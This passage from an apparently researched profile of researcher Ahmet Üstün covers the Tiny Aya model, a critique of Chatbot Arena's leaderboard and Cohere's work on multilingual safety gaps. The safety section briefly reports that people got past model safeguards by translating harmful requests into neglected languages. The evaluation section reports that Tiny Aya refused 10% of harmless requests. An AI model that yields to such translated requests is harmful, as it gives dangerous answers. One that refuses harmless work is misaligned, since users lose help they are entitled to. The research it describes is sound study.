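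They again relied on translation for the instruction data, but did more to improve the translations than in 2024. Larger models rewrote some of the translated requests to sound natural and refer to local things. For part of the data, three models (Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's Command A) each answered in the target language, and Command A combined the best parts into one answer. English still has the largest share of every data mixture, because some of the data exists only in English.

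From the same pretrained model, the group then made four instruction-tuned versions. One learned from all regions. The other three specialised in South Asian languages; in European, West Asian and African languages; and in European, West Asian and Asia-Pacific languages. Specialising improved the chosen languages, but it could make a model less consistent at following instructions and less safe in other languages. The remedy was to merge each regional model with the all-region one by combining their weights, without further training. The simplest way is a weighted average:

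$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{region}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{global}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights and $\alpha$ for the regional model's share. The group tried this and two other formulas with several mixing strengths. They chose the versions with the best average scores but also checked the weakest languages and safety. UDapter had also blended sets of weights, but separately for each language.

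Preference training plays only a small part in Tiny Aya. The all-region model, Tiny Aya Global, received a short phase of it, mainly to teach it its name and which languages it supports, and to maintain safety.

| Model | Open-ended answers, 66 languages | Translation from English, 66 languages | School maths, 35 languages (%) | School maths, African languages (%) | Exam questions, 42 languages (%) |
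|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 86.9 | 43.5 | 52.8 | 39.2 | 44.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.6 | 38.9 | 55.4 | 17.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.3 | 30.5 | 60.9 | 6.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 81.1 | 36.1 | 62.5 | 20.9 | 54.8 |

The competitors are Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, each with about 4 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 rated the open-ended answers for accuracy, fluency, coherence and how well they followed the request. The group stopped using win rates during development because they had seen that these could be misleading. For example, an early version of Tiny Aya beat Gemma in more than 90% of Welsh comparisons because it could produce Welsh, regardless of quality.

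Tiny Aya is best at open-ended answers and translation, and its open-ended scores vary much less between languages than those of the other models, with a standard deviation of 6 points against 25 for Gemma 3. However, the 66 languages are ones Tiny Aya's makers chose to support, and the other models may not support all of them. Tiny Aya is behind in maths and on exam questions, except for maths in African languages, where its score of 39% is low but about twice the next best. The number of languages alone can't explain the weaker results, since Qwen3 covers 119 languages and does better on both. Qwen3 was also trained on six times as much text.

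The regional models improved on Tiny Aya Global mainly in translation, by 5.5 points for South Asian languages but only 1.7 for African ones. In a safety test in ten languages, Tiny Aya Global responded safely to 91% of harmful requests on average, and to 87% in its worst language. The test was not fully independent, because Command A judged the responses and had also produced answers used in Tiny Aya's safety training. In a separate English test, Tiny Aya Global refused 10% of harmless requests, compared with 4% for Gemma 3.

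### Is Tiny Aya really balanced?

A study from Üstün's old university was less favourable. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) concluded that Tiny Aya "remains heavily skewed towards high resource languages". They used MultiBLiMP, a grammar test that Jaap Jumelet had built with Arianna Bisazza and others. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "the points system acts as a guide" and "the points system act as a guide". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

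The test covers 101 languages, which Chen and Jumelet sorted by how much text each has on the web. The third column of the table comes from comparing these languages with the list in the Tiny Aya paper. The scores are for the pretrained models, before instruction tuning.

| Amount of web text | Languages tested | Of these, covered by Tiny Aya | Tiny Aya (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
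| Very large | 7 | 7 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| Large | 38 | 29 | 88.0 | 96.8 |
| Medium | 20 | 4 | 74.1 | 86.6 |
| Little or none | 36 | 1 | 62.1 | 66.7 |

The scores do fall steeply, but so does Tiny Aya's language coverage, and all six model families in the study show a similar decline in scores. The bottom group includes extinct languages such as Gothic, Hittite and Phrygian. Wolof is the only language in that group that Tiny Aya covers. Tiny Aya Global scored 87% on it, compared with 78% for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, a model eight times its size. The averages are therefore a poor measure of how evenly Tiny Aya performs across the languages it was meant for.

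The Hindi result is better evidence against it. Tiny Aya covers Hindi, and the test has more than 1,400 Hindi pairs, yet the pretrained model scored 67%, while Gemma 3 4B scored 99%. The pretrained Tiny Aya model scored 96.5% on Urdu, which has nearly the same grammar as Hindi but a different script, so the problem may be how the model handles Hindi's script rather than its grammar.

The study tests only whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects, so it does not contradict Tiny Aya's results in translation or open-ended writing. After instruction tuning, Tiny Aya's overall grammar score averaged 74.6% over the 101 languages, close to those of similarly sized models such as Gemma 3 4B (74.4%) and Qwen3 4B (75.3%).

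A small model can apparently write and translate fairly evenly in about 70 languages. It is less clear whether it can also reason well in them, and people are now using Tiny Aya to study this. *Building Multilingual Bridges*, a September 2026 study of reasoning in many languages, uses the pretrained version for all its experiments. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker* describes a version that writes out its reasoning in English and mentions another that reasons in the language of the request.

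### Other research and his present role

Üstün has also worked on making models more efficient to train and run. ML Anthology's page *Üstün, Ahmet* lists several of his papers on mixtures of experts, models that use only some of their parts for each token. He is last author of one, *Nexus* (2024), and tenth of eleven authors on another, *BAM!* (2024). He is also eighth of nine on *To Code or Not to Code* (2025), about adding program code to pretraining data. Salamanca and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that code also helps with ordinary language and reasoning, and they included code in Tiny Aya's training.

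He still works with researchers at Groningen, and is the last of five authors on *EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. *EAGER* reduces the computation needed for a model to attempt a problem many times. It starts a new attempt only where the model is unsure of the next token, and uses the saved computation on harder problems. On a set of competition maths problems, the share that a 3-billion-parameter model solved at least once rose from 53% to 73%. The version that achieved this needs the answer key to find the unsolved problems, so it suits training better than ordinary use. Without the key, the gains were at most 12%.

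Hooker, who had run Cohere Labs since 2022, announced her departure in summer 2025, and Cohere promoted Marzieh Fadaee to replace her, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. Hooker is now at Adaption Labs. Joelle Pineau, who previously led Meta's fundamental AI research lab, oversees Cohere Labs as the company's chief AI officer.

Üstün now seems to work mainly at Cohere rather than Cohere Labs. The Meetup notice for his online talk in March 2026, *How to make AI more accessible across the Globe?*, describes him as a research scientist and technical lead at Cohere. It says he leads the Code Agents team, which develops autonomous coding systems, and names him as a core developer of Aya Expanse, Tiny Aya and Aya Vision, which also handles images. The Tiny Aya paper from the same month lists him under Cohere, not Cohere Labs. He is 24th of its 26 authors and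 one of three "principal senior advisors", with Julia Kreutzer and Fadaee. He has probably kept some connection with the lab, because the ICML version of EAGER gives both affiliations. His website is out of date and still describes him as a doctoral student.

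## What positions on AI evaluation and safety has he put his name to?

Most of the views in this section come from papers with many authors, so they belong to the whole group, and Üstün may not have written any of the wording. Of the two most important papers, both from 2025, one criticises Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, and the other argues that work on AI safety neglects most of the world's languages. Üstün is sixth of 13 authors on the first and 13th of 16 on the second, and he is not a corresponding author of either.

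### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. LMArena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard (now called Arena), instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

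$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time. A program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. Two models can be compared without meeting, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles.

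### Why the best of several scores is too high

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mainly criticizes private testing. A company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see their scores and publish only the best. Each score depends partly on luck because it is based on a limited number of votes, so the highest score tends to be a lucky one.

Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With two copies the excess is about 6 points, and with 27 it is about 20.

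The bias does not depend on the normal distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single score is at most $x$. The best of $N$ independent scores is at most $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $F(x)^N$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{single score}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-F(x)^N\big)\,dx$$

When $N$ is at least 2, $F(x)^N$ is smaller than $F(x)$ wherever $F(x)$ is between 0 and 1. The best of two or more scores is therefore too high on average if the scores vary by chance.

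Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest-scoring one also brings a genuine gain. If the true scores of the ten variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best measured score would be about 34 points above the family's average. Roughly four-fifths of that would be real improvement, and the remaining 7 points would be luck.

Even the real part of the improvement is measured by the preferences of the Arena's voters, and it may not carry over to other uses. In April 2025, LMArena acknowledged that Meta had customised the leaderboard version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for human preference. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

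### Private testing: the evidence and LMArena's reply

The group studied records of about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. LMArena left private tests out of the data it released, so the researchers also ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. The method is approximate. For example, some of LMArena's own experimental models said they were ChatGPT, and the group had to reassign them.

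In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to the paper's first version, LMArena rejected the charge that an unstated policy favoured a few companies, but did not dispute the count of 27. It wrote that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more. LMArena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

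Both sides have a point. The rules were public, but LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording was unclear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and the right to test privately still favours providers that know about it over those that don't.

The size of the advantage is also disputed. The group simulated variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score as the number of variants grew. In the main text they report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points from ten. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. This criticism is fair, and the simulated gain also includes real differences in quality. LMArena estimated the bias at about 11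 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure is plausible, since a rough calculation for 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each gives about 14 points.

The researchers also tried private testing themselves. They entered two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

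LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between scores can exploit noise. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is more than chance would usually produce and probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked. The experiment covered only two pairs, so it illustrates the problem but can't measure its typical size. Nobody outside the companies and LMArena knows how much Meta gained from its 27 variants.

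### Who gets the data

Developers receive the requests that users send to their models and can train on those requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

LMArena objected to the first version's figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The two open categories in the revised paper add up to 38.6%, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how to group the models.

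One cause of the imbalance is how often the Arena shows each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34% of the battles the group collected, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI exceeded about 3%. These are peaks from daily samples of 100 to 200 battles, so they overstate normal rates, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that this was in its policy.

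To test whether the data helps, the group trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users.

| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard (%) | MMLU exam questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
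| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The paper's headline claim of a 112% gain comes from the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge, not the Arena itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Arena data would double a model's win rate among human voters. It is good evidence that such data helps with the kind of request Arena users send, though the exam scores suggest that the benefit is narrow. Also, 7.3% of the requests Cohere received from Arena users in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

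### Models that disappear

The group found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Retiring models can distort scores because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired multilingual model would have missed this shift, and its old results would still influence other models' scores. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the ranking. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but it does not measure how much the real leaderboard was affected. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, but its reply did not address the statistical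 argument.

### Cohere's own interest

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Cohere's newest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time, according to the Canadian business publication The Logic. Co-founder Nick Frosst had already said that the leaderboard did not show whether models suited Cohere's business customers. The Allen Institute, where one of the other five authors worked, also had models on the leaderboard.

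*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses Cohere's involvement. The study began after the company noticed that Aya Expanse appeared in few battles and asked the organisers about it in November 2024. This conflict of interest does not affect the proof, and others can check many of the counts against public data, but it is a reason for caution about the harsher judgments, such as the description of large labs' conduct as "a new low for the AI research field". The wording was slightly softer when the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. The preprint's abstract names Meta as the company with 27 variants, whereas the conference abstract refers to "one provider".

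### What the Arena has changed

The group made five main recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted: providers receive the results of private tests privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
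| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for reliability and user experience |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

LMArena's public list of retired models dates from June 2025, according to the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of its rules. In that version, LMArena also promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard, but the current rules mention only "a fraction" of the Arena's data. A company that wants a score before launch must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode.

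The most relevant change to private testing came in September 2025, when LMArena began labelling a model's score "preliminary" if the company had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes come in, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. LMArena had first proposed such a label only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. In May 2026 it also began correcting scores for two biases it had found in a new kind of battle, one of them a preference for the answer on the left.

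New votes reduce the bias, as LMArena argued. If the Arena pools equal numbers of old and new votes, the bias halves. But a model can enter the leaderboard with 1,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. The best of ten identical variants would therefore still start about 17 points too high. The label warns readers about this bias but does not remove it.

Arena also has a new conflict of interest, because some of the companies it ranks may be customers of its paid evaluation service. The service sells performance analysis to AI developers and other businesses, and had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, as Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

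### How language gaps become safety gaps

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) was written for policymakers as well as researchers. Its argument starts from the scarcity of data in most languages. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests mainly with English examples, and this training carries over imperfectly to other languages. A speaker of a neglected language may then receive harmful answers without looking for them. Someone with bad intentions can also translate a request into such a language to get around the safeguards, so a weakness in one language puts everyone at risk.

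The gap also tends to widen because developers increasingly use models to write training text and judge the results, and both methods work worst in languages that models handle badly. In those languages, developers have less to train on and less reliable ways to measure progress. Human data is also hard to get. Aya began with 35 motivated volunteers for Burmese, but they withdrew as civil war broke out in Myanmar.

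Much of the evidence comes from earlier studies by others. In 2024, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave more harmful and more irrelevant answers in low-resource languages. Some researchers had bypassed safeguards by translating requests, and others had found gender stereotypes in translations into Bengali and Turkish. The Cohere group adds lessons from Aya, including the safety training that sharply reduced harmful answers from Aya 101.

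The group argues that translating English safety tests is not enough. A translated request can lose its harmful meaning, which could make a model look safer than it is. Some things are also offensive or dangerous only in a particular place. For one test set, paid speakers of eight languages wrote harmful requests themselves and marked each as harmful everywhere or only locally. General tests are culturally biased too. In the MMLU exam, 28% of the questions require knowledge of a particular culture, and about 85% of the geography questions in the group's analysis concern only North America or Europe.

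Peppin and colleagues ask governments and other funders to pay for open test sets, both translated and locally written, and for long-term work by speakers of endangered languages. They want more computing power for researchers where it is scarce, and they want developers to report which languages each model supports and how well it performs in each. They also call for regular analysis of which languages published safety work covers, since neither the 2024 Seoul safety commitments by 16 AI companies nor the EU's work on its AI code of practice gave languages a prominent place.

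These are requests for money and openness, and do not include licensing or limits on releasing models. All 16 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it would benefit if governments paid more attention to languages.

### Does newer evidence support the argument?

The claim that developers and researchers neglect most languages has held up well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that safety training rarely takes place outside English, and then only in a few high-resource languages, and that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages. The Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, so it has little reason to exaggerate this failing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a broad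 review from May 2026, calls multilingual safety "massively underrepresented" in research.

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) extends the argument to people who mix languages, such as Hindi and English, in one sentence. Users in poorer countries often get models with safety filters designed in English, and failures mostly harm groups that are already marginalised. The list of supported languages that the Cohere group recommends would not reveal this problem.

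The size of the safety gap today is less clear. Limited testing does not prove that models fail more often, and the GPT-4 results come from a model that developers have long since surpassed. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) identifies two problems with the tests. Most check only whether a model refuses a harmful request, so they miss cases where it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. They can also score poor grammar as poor safety in languages that a model writes badly. Similarly, Aya 101's Zulu answers seemed less harmful partly because they were less usable. Tiny Aya's fairly even safety scores across ten languages suggest that developers can narrow the gap when they train for it.

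### Has he spoken about catastrophic risk or regulation?

A search for talks, posts and interviews found none in which Üstün gives his own view on Chatbot Arena, AI regulation or catastrophic risks such as people losing control of advanced AI. His public talks have been about Aya and making AI accessible around the world. In the papers he has co-written, safety mostly means preventing harmful or biased answers and stopping people from getting around safeguards.
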